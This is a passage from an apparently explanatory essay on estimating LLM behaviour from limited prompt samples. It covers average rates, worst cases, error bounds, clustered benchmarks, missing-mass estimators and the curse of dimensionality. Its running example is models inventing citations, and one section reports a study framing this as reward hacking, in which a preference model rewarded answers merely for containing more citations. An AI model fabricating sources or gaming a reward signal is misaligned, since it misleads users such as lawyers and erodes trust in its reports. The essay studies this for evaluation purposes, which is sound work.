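# Estimating how AI systems behave across very large prompt spaces from limited samples

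## Prompts, outputs and the quantities one might estimate

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces another text in reply. Developers, regulators and customers want to know how such a model behaves, for example how often it answers correctly or makes things up. To find out, they run it on some prompts and grade the replies. These prompts are a tiny part of those the model could receive, so any general statement about its behaviour is an inference from a sample. The sample size they need depends heavily on what they want to estimate, and "how the model behaves" can mean several quite different things.

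### How many prompts there are

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $10^5$ choices for each token in a prompt, so there are $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens (about a sentence).

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) lists vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2, 128,256 for Llama 3 and 200,019 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even the smallest of these vocabularies allows about $10^{90}$ different 20-token prompts. Prompts can also be much longer. GPT-4o accepts up to 128,000 tokens, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), and the number of different prompts of that length has nearly 680,000 digits.

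Almost all of these texts are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to test exhaustively. If only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would be $10^{20}$ sensible prompts of 20 tokens, and running a billion of them every second would take about 3,000 years. The prompt space, meaning the set of all inputs a model could be given, also includes every long conversation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day.

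### Two draws and a grade

Some possible prompts are common, but most never occur. A prompt distribution gives the probability of each prompt in a stated setting, such as a particular test set or a month of real use. Every statement about how often a model does something assumes such a distribution.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt make up its output distribution. Users can often set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always takes the most likely token, but answers from commercial services usually still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of this remaining variation to server load, because the number of requests a server handles together changes the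 order of some additions, which changes the rounding. In creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in outputs to repeated sampling from the same model.

A grader, which can be a person, a rule or a model, then decides whether the output shows the behaviour in question. For example, the behaviour might be inventing a citation, which is a familiar problem in court. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected 1,600 court documents from 35 countries that contain AI errors, including invented cases.

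An experiment by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, involves both draws and the grader. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it, running each model repeatedly. Their rule-based grader searched four bibliographic indexes for the title and marked the reference as fabricated if no paper matched. Individual models fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, and the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3%.

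The rule counts refusals as responses, and this affects how the models rank. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give any reference 52.1% of the time. Among the responses in which it did answer, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated in 13.0% of its responses and hardly ever declined. Opus 4.8 therefore has a lower rate than Sonnet 4.5 if refusals are counted, but a higher one if they are excluded. Further sampling cannot settle whether to count them.

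Some notation helps from here on. Write $x$ for a prompt, $o$ for an output, and $B(o)$ for the grader's label, which is 1 if the output contains an invented citation and 0 otherwise. The prompt-level rate is

$$p(x) = \Pr[B(o) = 1 \mid x],$$

the probability that this one prompt produces an invented citation when the model answers it. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability.

### Five things to estimate

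Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) say in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that an evaluation would ideally describe the whole distribution of a system's behaviour for every possible input. In practice, evaluators report summaries of that distribution. Five target quantities cover most of what they want to know.

The average rate is $\mu = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)]$, where $D$ is the prompt distribution. This is the chance that a randomly drawn prompt, answered once, yields an invented citation. It depends on both the model and $D$, so a model's fabrication rate is defined only for a specified prompt distribution. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found a fabrication rate of 74.1% when prompts asked for "recent and influential" references and 55.0% when they asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. When the prompts raised the same topics without requesting references,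 the ten models produced no citations in 3,030 responses. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, held the models fixed and changed only the wording of the prompt. A request for citations shifted the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models (those given further training to follow instructions and please users) than in the base models they came from.

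Even with a published benchmark, that distribution could be either exactly the questions in the benchmark or the wider population of similar questions. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls accuracy on the first "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the second "generalized accuracy". The score may be the same for both, but the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because the benchmark could have contained different questions.

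The distribution of prompt-level rates keeps more detail. For each threshold $t$, it gives the share of prompts, under $D$, whose rate is at most $t$. It also gives tail quantiles, such as the rate that only one prompt in a thousand exceeds. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on these quantiles because the few prompts with the highest rates often account for much of the risk.

The function $p$ assigns a rate to every prompt, including those nobody has tried. An evaluator who knew only the distribution of these rates might know that 1% of prompts are bad. If she also knew $p$, she could identify those prompts and send them to a human checker.

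The full distribution of outputs gives the probability of every possible text in answer to a prompt, without using a grader. It is useful when one doesn't know in advance which feature of the output will matter. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%, so a grader that checked only this would rate them almost equal. But among those real papers, Opus 4.6 listed the authors correctly 78.7% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 only 28.7%.

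The last quantity is the worst prompt's rate, the maximum of $p(x)$ over some set of prompts. It doesn't depend on the prompt distribution, so rare prompts count as much as common ones. Over the entire prompt space, the maximum is close to trivial, because a prompt can dictate a fake reference and ask the model to repeat it. The maximum over sincere requests for a source is closer to what people mean. Jones and colleagues study a related but milder quantity, the highest rate among $n$ prompts drawn from the prompt distribution, which depends on both $n$ and the distribution.

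### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each invent a citation in 1% of responses, averaged across prompts. The first has a 1% chance of doing so on every prompt. The second always does so on 1% of prompts, perhaps requests about one obscure field, and never on the rest.

| Target quantity | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1% | 1% |
| Distribution of prompt-level rates | every prompt at 1% | 99% of prompts at 0%, 1% of prompts at 100% |
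| Rate at every prompt | the same everywhere | 100% inside the obscure field, 0% outside |
| Full distribution of outputs | an invention possible in answer to any prompt | an invention certain inside the field, impossible outside |
| Worst prompt | 1% | 100% |

An evaluator who runs each test prompt once cannot tell these models apart, however many prompts she draws, because each result has a 1% chance of being a failure under either model. She could estimate the average failure rate very precisely without learning whether the worst prompt fails one time in a hundred or every time. Running each prompt twice would help her tell them apart, because the patchy model's failures would all repeat and the even model's almost never would.

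Users would notice the difference when they repeat a question. A lawyer who distrusts a citation and asks the even model again will nearly always get a real one, but the patchy model will invent something every time on a bad prompt. Someone who asks the even model the same question 100 times has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, chance of at least one invention, whatever the question, while with the patchy model only one question in a hundred carries any risk. More generally, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that how fast a model's average success climbs with more attempts depends on the distribution of success rates across problems, and especially on how many problems have rates close to zero.

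For other purposes the two models are equivalent. If 100 people each send one independently drawn prompt, the chance that at least one of them receives an invented citation is 63% under either model, because that chance depends only on the average rate.

A standard identity makes the contrast exact. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies it to model evaluations:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}.$$

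Data variance comes from differences in rate between prompts, and prediction variance comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. Both models have a total variance of $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$, which is all prediction variance in the even model and all data variance in the patchy model.

Real systems lie between these extremes, but the pattern does occur. NIST describes two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and their accuracy varied more between questions. When judging whether logical arguments were valid, they were less consistent on each question, and their accuracy varied less between questions.

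Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a score for this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, compute its success rate $\hat p_t$, and average $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ over tasks, so a system that always succeeds or always fails on any given task scores 1. When the average failure rate is 50%, a system that fails equally often on every task scores 0, while one that always fails on some tasks and never on the others scores 1. When the average failure rate is 1%, the two systems score 0.96 and 1. The score therefore barely distinguishes them when failures are rare, and one has to look at the distribution of per-task rates directly.

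### Giving prompts coordinates

Estimating $p(x)$ at an untested prompt requires data from tested prompts that resemble it. The usual measure of resemblance comes from a text embedding model, which converts each text into a fixed-length list of coordinates and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), for instance, gives each evaluation question 1,024 coordinates and measures the cosine distance between questions, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their coordinate vectors.

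"Dimension" can mean the number of coordinates or the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the prompts vary locally. The intrinsic dimension may be far smaller.

The dimension of a set of prompts and the distances between them depend on the chosen embedding. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) stresses that the similarity an embedding model learns depends entirely on its training. To measure how much the choice of model matters, Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, ran ten embedding models, one with 384 coordinates and the others with 768, on the titles and abstracts of 500,000 scientific papers. The broad arrangement of disciplines was similar across models. But within a discipline and period, two models shared on average only eight of the 25 papers nearest to a given paper, and they could differ on which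 discipline's papers were more spread out.

That model also processed only the first 256 tokens under its standard settings, so it cut off the text of almost half the papers. It would give identical coordinates to two long conversations that shared their first 256 tokens, however much they differed afterwards. Prompts with similar coordinates can also produce different behaviour. Naser's requests for recent and for seminal references used the same sentence structure and would probably be close together in most embeddings, but their fabrication rates differed by 19 points.

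### Preferences as a parallel case

Human preferences have much the same structure. Developers show a person a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. The choice varies with the prompt, the answers and the person, and the same person may choose differently on another day. Let $q(x, a, b, h)$ be the probability that person $h$ prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ on prompt $x$. One can estimate its average, its distribution over people, or the whole function. Here too, different distributions can have the same average. If answer $a$ wins 50% of the time, everyone may be indifferent, or half the people may always choose it and the other half never.

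Developers train a reward model, a learned function that scores answers, on such comparisons. The model can learn to reward the wrong feature. Naboulsi trained a preference model only on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The model ranked the answers of post-trained models higher 86% of the time, and a check that held the number of citations fixed showed that it was rewarding answers for having more citations.

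### Estimators and their errors

An estimator is a rule for turning a sample into a guess at the target quantity. For the average rate, the obvious estimator is to draw prompts, run each one once, and report the fraction of outputs that the grader marks. If this were repeated many times with fresh samples, the bias would be the gap between the average guess and the true value, and the variance would measure how much the guesses scatter around their average. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. How fast this error shrinks as the sample grows differs greatly between targets.

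Wang gives a simple example of variance. If a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a randomly drawn true-or-false question, its score on 100 such questions has a standard deviation of 5. If it scores 50 and another model scores 52, the difference could easily be due to chance.

That calculation assumes independent sampling, in which each draw comes from the same distribution and the result of one carries no information about the next. Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent draws from the prompt distribution. Topaz and colleagues graded 24,518 responses based on only 69 passages and found 55.4% fabricated. If the responses had been independent, the 95% margin of error would have been about 0.6 percentage points either way. When the researchers resampled whole passages to account for the dependence, they got an interval of 50.2% to 60.5%, about eight times as wide as under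 independence.

A larger sample reduces variance but leaves many biases in place, such as those caused by a faulty grader. Naser checked 75 citations that the matching rule had classed as fabricated and found that 8 were real. Such errors would inflate the estimated fabrication rate at any sample size. Naboulsi's grader was a language model that looked citations up on the web. Its searches degraded during the study and it failed to confirm works that exist, so the rates from that period are upper bounds.

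Bias can also arise when a method that suits one quantity is used to estimate another. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 random prompts, measures each prompt-level rate perfectly, and reports the highest as her estimate of the worst prompt. Her estimate can be too low but never too high. With the patchy model, she has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of missing the obscure field, and she would then report a worst case of 0% when the truth is 100%. The mean of the same 100 rates, however, is an unbiased estimate of the average. The difficulty with worst cases is general. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, cannot in general certify that a rule holds without exception.

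## Average rates: why dimension does not matter for them

The simple estimator of the average rate $\mu$ is $\hat\mu$, the fraction of marked outputs among $n$ prompts drawn independently from the prompt distribution $D$ and run once each. Each label equals 1 with probability $\mu$, however much the rates $p(x)$ vary between prompts. The labels therefore behave like $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\mu$, and the variance of the fraction of heads is

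$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}.$$

The formula includes the number of prompts tested, but not the number that exist, their length, or the dimension of their embeddings. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for the United States as for Iceland.

This guarantee requires prompts to be sampled independently from $D$. Wu and colleagues point out that it needs no assumptions about the model. But it holds only for $D$, and real users may send prompts from a different distribution.

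### How many prompts a given accuracy takes

Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, holds for every sample size and every value of $\mu$:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof bounds the average of $e^{\lambda(B-\mu)}$ for a single label $B$. Because $B$ lies between 0 and 1, this average is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for any $\lambda$. The labels are independent, so the $n$ bounds can be multiplied together. Markov's inequality then shows that the sample average exceeds $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-n\lambda\varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8}$. Choosing $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ minimizes this bound, giving $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for falling below $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$ or more, and adding the two gives the factor of 2 in front of the exponential.

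If the evaluator will accept a probability $\delta$ of missing by more than $\varepsilon$, she needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence, that is $\ln(40)/0.0002$, or about 18,400 prompts. A margin of 5 points takes only 738, and a margin of 0.1 points takes 1.8 million, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the margin. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% at the 1-point margin only about doubles the sample, to 38,000.

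The required sample also grows slowly with the number of behaviours measured on the same prompts. To keep 1,000 average rates within 1 point simultaneously, the evaluator can divide $\delta$ by 1,000, which raises the sample to about 53,000 prompts. The sample can grow much faster with the number of prompt distributions. Wu and colleagues prove that $m$ distributions can require on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ prompts if nothing relates them, since a test on one may then carry no information about the others.

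Hoeffding's bound allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a rate of 50%. Most published error bars instead use the normal approximation, $\hat\mu \pm 1.96$ standard errors, where the standard error is the estimated standard deviation of $\hat\mu$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. With the normal approximation, a 1-point margin takes about 9,600 prompts when the rate is 50% and only 380 when it is 1%. But a 1-point margin isn't very informative when the rate itself is 1%. Estimating that rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 38,000 prompts, and rarer behaviours need even more.

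The approximation also breaks down on small benchmarks, which are common where experts must write the questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson score interval, a different formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both intervals have a lower end of about 84%.

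### When no prompt fails

Safety tests often end with no failures at all. If the true rate is $\mu$, the chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-\mu)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-\mu)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 sampled prompts can say with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A service that handles a billion prompts a day could still produce nearly a million failures daily. Those failures might all come from the roughly one in a thousand prompts that fail every time.

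The rule still gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's, which would only put the rate below 2.2% on the same evidence. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, 3,000 clean labels support a bound of about 1 in 500.

### More prompts or more repeats

Suppose the evaluator runs each of $n$ prompts $k$ times and averages everything. The data variance, between prompts, and the prediction variance, between answers to the same prompt, then shrink at different speeds:

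$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nk}.$$

Repeats reduce only the second part, while new prompts reduce both.

Miller considers a case where the prompt-level rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $\mathrm{Var}(p) = 1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = 1/6$. For a fixed number of prompts, sampling two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance of the estimated average rate by a third. Sampling four cuts it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

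With 1,200 outputs, the evaluator's standard error is 1.4 percentage points if she runs 1,200 different prompts once each, and 2.9 points if she runs 120 prompts ten times each. Even if she knew the exact rate for each of those 120 prompts, her standard error would be 2.6 points, still higher than with one output from each of 1,200 prompts.

This holds generally. For a fixed total $N = nk$, the variance equals $(k\,\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)])/N$, which never falls as $k$ rises. Repeats pay off when new prompts are expensive. If writing a prompt costs $c$ times as much as running and grading one answer, the best number of repeats is about

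$$k = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}}.$$

In Miller's case, with prompts that cost 50 times as much as answers, this gives $k = 10$.

Repeating a prompt improves the estimate of the average as much as running a new one for the even model, which fails 1% of the time on every prompt, but adds nothing for the patchy model, which always fails on 1% of prompts. Running some prompts twice also lets the evaluator estimate how much the failure rates vary. The share of these prompts on which both answers fail estimates the average of $p^2$, and subtracting $\hat\mu^2$ gives an estimate of $\mathrm{Var}(p)$.

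Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the second part of the variance. If the rates on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at normal temperature, then at temperature zero each rate becomes 0 or 1. The variance between prompts triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce the total variance. The change can also shift the average.

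Repeats are more useful when comparing two models on the same questions. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so subtracting one score from the other on each question removes much of the variation between questions. Wang found that most of the remaining variation usually comes from differences between repeated answers. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, an unpaired test can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is at least 11 percentage points. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers lowers that to 2 to 4 points. This doesn't make repeats a good substitute for new prompts when estimating one model's rate.

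### Related prompts

All the sample sizes so far assume independent prompts. Benchmarks often contain groups of related prompts, such as several questions about one passage or one question in several languages. If a model misreads the passage, it may get every question about it wrong. The error bars should then be wider than they would be for independent prompts, as with the repeated passages in the study by Topaz and colleagues.

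The usual correction adds up the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of questions in the same group:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \ne j}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s),$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ of group $c$ and $\bar s$ is the overall mean. If scores within a group are unrelated, the extra sum is close to zero. If they always agree, each group counts as one observation.

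Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain questions about passages of text, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Since variance is inversely proportional to sample size, multiplying a benchmark's number of questions by the squared ratio of its uncorrected to corrected standard error gives the equivalent number of independent questions.

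| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has barely a third as many questions as DROP but gives almost three times as much information about the average.

Near-duplicates generated from templates can be worse. With groups of $m$ prompts and a correlation $\rho$ between results in the same group, the variance of the estimated rate is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what independent prompts would give. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 templates, fills in each one 100 ways, and the correlation is 0.5. Her 10,000 prompts give about as much precision as 198 independent ones, and even a million versions of each template would not raise that number above 200.

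Clustering affects the rule of three in the same way. If an evaluator tests 3,000 prompts without a failure, but they come from 30 templates and all versions of a template succeed or fail together, she has only 30 independent observations and an upper bound of almost 10%. The clustered formula does not correct for this, because with no failures every deviation from the mean is zero, and so is the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also give intervals with poor coverage on small benchmarks, and they favour a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

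### The whole distribution of one score

Some graders give a score instead of a yes or no, for example the toxicity of an answer from 0 to 1. The evaluator may then want the whole distribution of scores. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a random prompt, answered once, scores at most $t$, and let $\hat F_n(t)$ be the fraction of her $n$ test outputs that do. At any single $t$, this is just another average rate. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound, with the constant that Pascal Massart established in 1990, covers every $t$ at once:

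$$\Pr\left(\sup_t |\hat F_n(t) - F(t)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the same as Hoeffding's, so the 18,400 prompts that put one average within 1 point also put the entire curve within 1 point. This works because a single score orders all outputs along a line. The fraction below one threshold is closely tied to the fraction below the next, which leaves little room for independent errors at many points on the curve.

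An error of 1 percentage point in $F$ matters little in the middle of the distribution but a great deal in the upper tail. The evaluator's estimate of the 95th percentile will lie between the true 94th and 96th percentiles. Her estimate of the 99.9th has no useful upper limit, because the bound allows up to 1% of outputs to score higher than anything she saw.

The bound applies to scores the evaluator observes, so it does not cover the distribution of prompt-level rates $p(x)$, which she can only estimate. If she estimates each rate from ten answers, almost 10% of prompts will appear to have a rate of 10% or more under the even model, although every true rate is 1%. Sampling more prompts would give her a more precise estimate of this distorted distribution, but only more answers per prompt would remove the distortion.

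### Failures of a type not yet seen

The evaluator might also ask how likely the next prompt is to reveal a type of failure that testing has missed. The total probability of all types absent from a sample is called the missing mass. I. J. Good published an estimator for it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If $f_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once among $n$ draws, the estimate is

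$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose 1,000 prompts produce 60 failures, and the evaluator sorts them into types, such as a real author with an invented title or a real paper in the wrong journal. If 12 of the types occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next prompt produces a new type of failure is $12/1{,}000$, or 1.2%. The estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type is $12/60$, or 20%.

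This works because a prompt's result would have been new, given the other 999, exactly when its type occurs once in the sample. So $f_1/n$ is the fraction of draws that would have been new given the rest, and on average it equals the missing mass after $n-1$ draws. The missing mass can only fall with further draws, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a bias that shrinks like $1/n$, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives an overall error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, with neither rate depending on how many types exist.

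Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimator to fuzzing, in which a program tests software by running it on many generated inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library, the fuzzer had found no crash, and 447 execution paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 7 in a million. Any crash would have to occur on a new path, so this was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a first crash. After 24 hours, the estimated chance of a new path had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

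Those figures describe inputs from the fuzzer, and people use software differently. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the same formula to reports from beta testers to estimate the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, though they call it an upper bound without that qualification. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the mean estimate was 8.1% and the mean true value was 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples. A developer who wants to be confident that an estimate is not too low has to add a margin.

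A margin computed for one fixed sample size is also invalid if the developer checks the estimate repeatedly and stops as soon as it is low enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that remains valid under such checking. The bound is based on the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the missing mass is already below a threshold. The gambler gains a little from each session without a new type of failure and loses when one appears, so large winnings are evidence that the missing mass is below the threshold.

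They tried it on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified failures and a clustering method had sorted them into 538 types. They resampled from these sessions so that they could compare the bound with the true missing mass, which fell from about 15% to below 10%. Certifying that the missing mass was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average.

The estimate depends on how the types are defined. In open text, nearly every prompt and every answer is unique. If each distinct text is its own type, then $f_1 = n$ and the estimated missing mass is 100%, however long testing goes on. If there are only two types, failure and success, the estimate drops to zero once each has occurred twice. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect in data from wearable sensors. Dividing the same recordings into 14, then 44, then 78 states raised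 the share of probability in states with too few examples each time. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that, with language models, a clustering method that fails to merge paraphrases also has this effect, because it splits one repeated type into several that each occur once.

The definition also affects estimates of what a model knows. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) asked models for mathematical theorems thousands of times, then used a formula related to Good-Turing to estimate how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. For GPT-4o, the theorems already seen were 59% of the estimated total when only names containing "theorem" counted, and 40% when lemmas, laws, formulas and the like also counted. Extrapolating that far is risky under any definition. Böhme reports that ecologists, who use these methods to count species,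 normally extrapolate to no more than twice the sample size.

A developer can usefully define a new failure by what she would do about it. Li, Hays and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if existing fixes would not prevent it. The missing mass is then the chance of a failure that she has not prepared for. This measure ignores severity, though, and a failure too rare to appear in any feasible sample could still be the most harmful.

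## How dimension slows the estimation of whole functions and distributions

Estimating an average takes relatively few samples because every tested prompt adds information about the same number. An evaluator who wants the whole function $p(x)$, the failure rate at every prompt, has to learn about each region of the prompt space separately. The number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension, and so does the sample she needs, a problem statisticians call the curse of dimensionality.

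### Counting cells

If every prompt has $d$ coordinates between 0 and 1, and the evaluator cuts each axis into pieces of length $h$, she gets $(1/h)^d$ cells. With $h = 0.1$, there are 100 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. In an embedding with 1,024 coordinates, just cutting each axis in half gives about $10^{308}$ cells. If results in one cell give no information about the others, she knows nothing about a cell until she has tested a prompt in it.

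Even then, a test at one prompt carries information about its neighbours only if the failure rate $p$ changes gradually. The simplest assumption is that the rates at two prompts differ by at most a constant $C$ times the distance between them. Statisticians call this smoothness $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 2$, the slope of $p$ also changes gradually. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (Fan and Gu, 2022) gives the general definition. A function has smoothness $\beta = r + s$, where $r$ is a whole number and $0 < s \le 1$, if its partial derivatives of order $r$ exist and differ between points $x$ and $z$ by at most $C\|x - z\|^s$.

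### Stone's rate

The evaluator tests $n$ prompts spread evenly over the space. In each cell she estimates $p$ by the fraction of failures there or, if $\beta$ is above 1, by fitting a polynomial to the cell's results. This estimate has two errors. The first comes from treating a cell as simpler than it is. It is of order $h^\beta$, so its square is of order $h^{2\beta}$. The second is chance. A cell receives about $nh^d$ prompts, which gives a variance of order $1/(nh^d)$. The squared error is therefore about

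$$h^{2\beta} + \frac{1}{nh^d}.$$

Small cells reduce the first term and increase the second. The two balance at $h = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, where the squared error is of order

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

No other method has a better exponent. Suppose $p$ is 50% except for one bump, up or down, in each cell. The smoothness assumption allows bumps of height about $h^\beta$. Telling an upward bump from a downward one is like detecting a coin's bias of that size, and it takes about $1/h^{2\beta}$ prompts in the cell. At the balancing value of $h$, each cell receives about that many. The evaluator will therefore guess wrong in a fixed share of cells, and each wrong guess produces a squared error of order $h^{2\beta}$.

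Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this is the minimax rate, the fastest that any estimator can guarantee for every function of the given smoothness. Stone also showed that the largest error anywhere in the space shrinks almost as fast as the typical error, with $n/\log n$ replacing $n$ in the rate.

The typical error is the square root of the squared error, so it shrinks like $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. Halving it takes $2^{2+d/\beta}$ times as much data. When $\beta = 1$, that is $2^{d+2}$ times as much, or 4,096 times in ten dimensions. Halving the error of an estimated average takes four times as much data in any dimension.

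| Dimension | Factor at $\beta = 1$ | Factor at $\beta = 2$ | Factor at $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 128 | 16 |
| 100 | $5 \times 10^{30}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 4.2 million |

Fan and Gu point out that the error doesn't shrink if the dimension grows as fast as the logarithm of the sample size. The natural logarithm of a billion is about 21. With a billion prompts, 21 dimensions and $\beta = 1$, the typical error is about 0.41 if the constant in front of the rate is 1. By comparison, guessing 50% everywhere requires no tests and is never wrong by more than 0.5.

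The same exponent appears in reinforcement learning, where a value function gives the total future reward that a system can expect from each state. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) cites a lower bound of about $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$ samples for learning this function to within $\varepsilon$ at every state, and its own method takes about $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$. For a single state, however, the part of the error that comes from simulation shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Similarly, running one prompt 10,000 times estimates how often a behavior occurs on that prompt to within about a percentage point, in any dimension. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with dimension only when every prompt needs an estimate.

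All of this assumes smoothness, which is doubtful for language models. The patchy model's rate jumps from 0 to 100% at the edge of its obscure field, so no positive $\beta$ describes it there. Test results can't confirm smoothness, because a narrow spike between the tested prompts would leave every result unchanged. But Stone's rate describes the hardest functions in the class. Estimation can take far less data when the function has a simpler structure or the prompts vary in only a few directions.

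### Whole distributions and the distance between them

An evaluator may instead want to learn about a distribution, such as how well her test prompts represent the prompts users send, or how a model's answers are distributed. She first needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If one pictures the distributions as two piles of earth, it is the cost of reshaping the first pile into the second. Formally,

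$$W(\mu, \nu) = \min \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{dist}(X, Y)],$$

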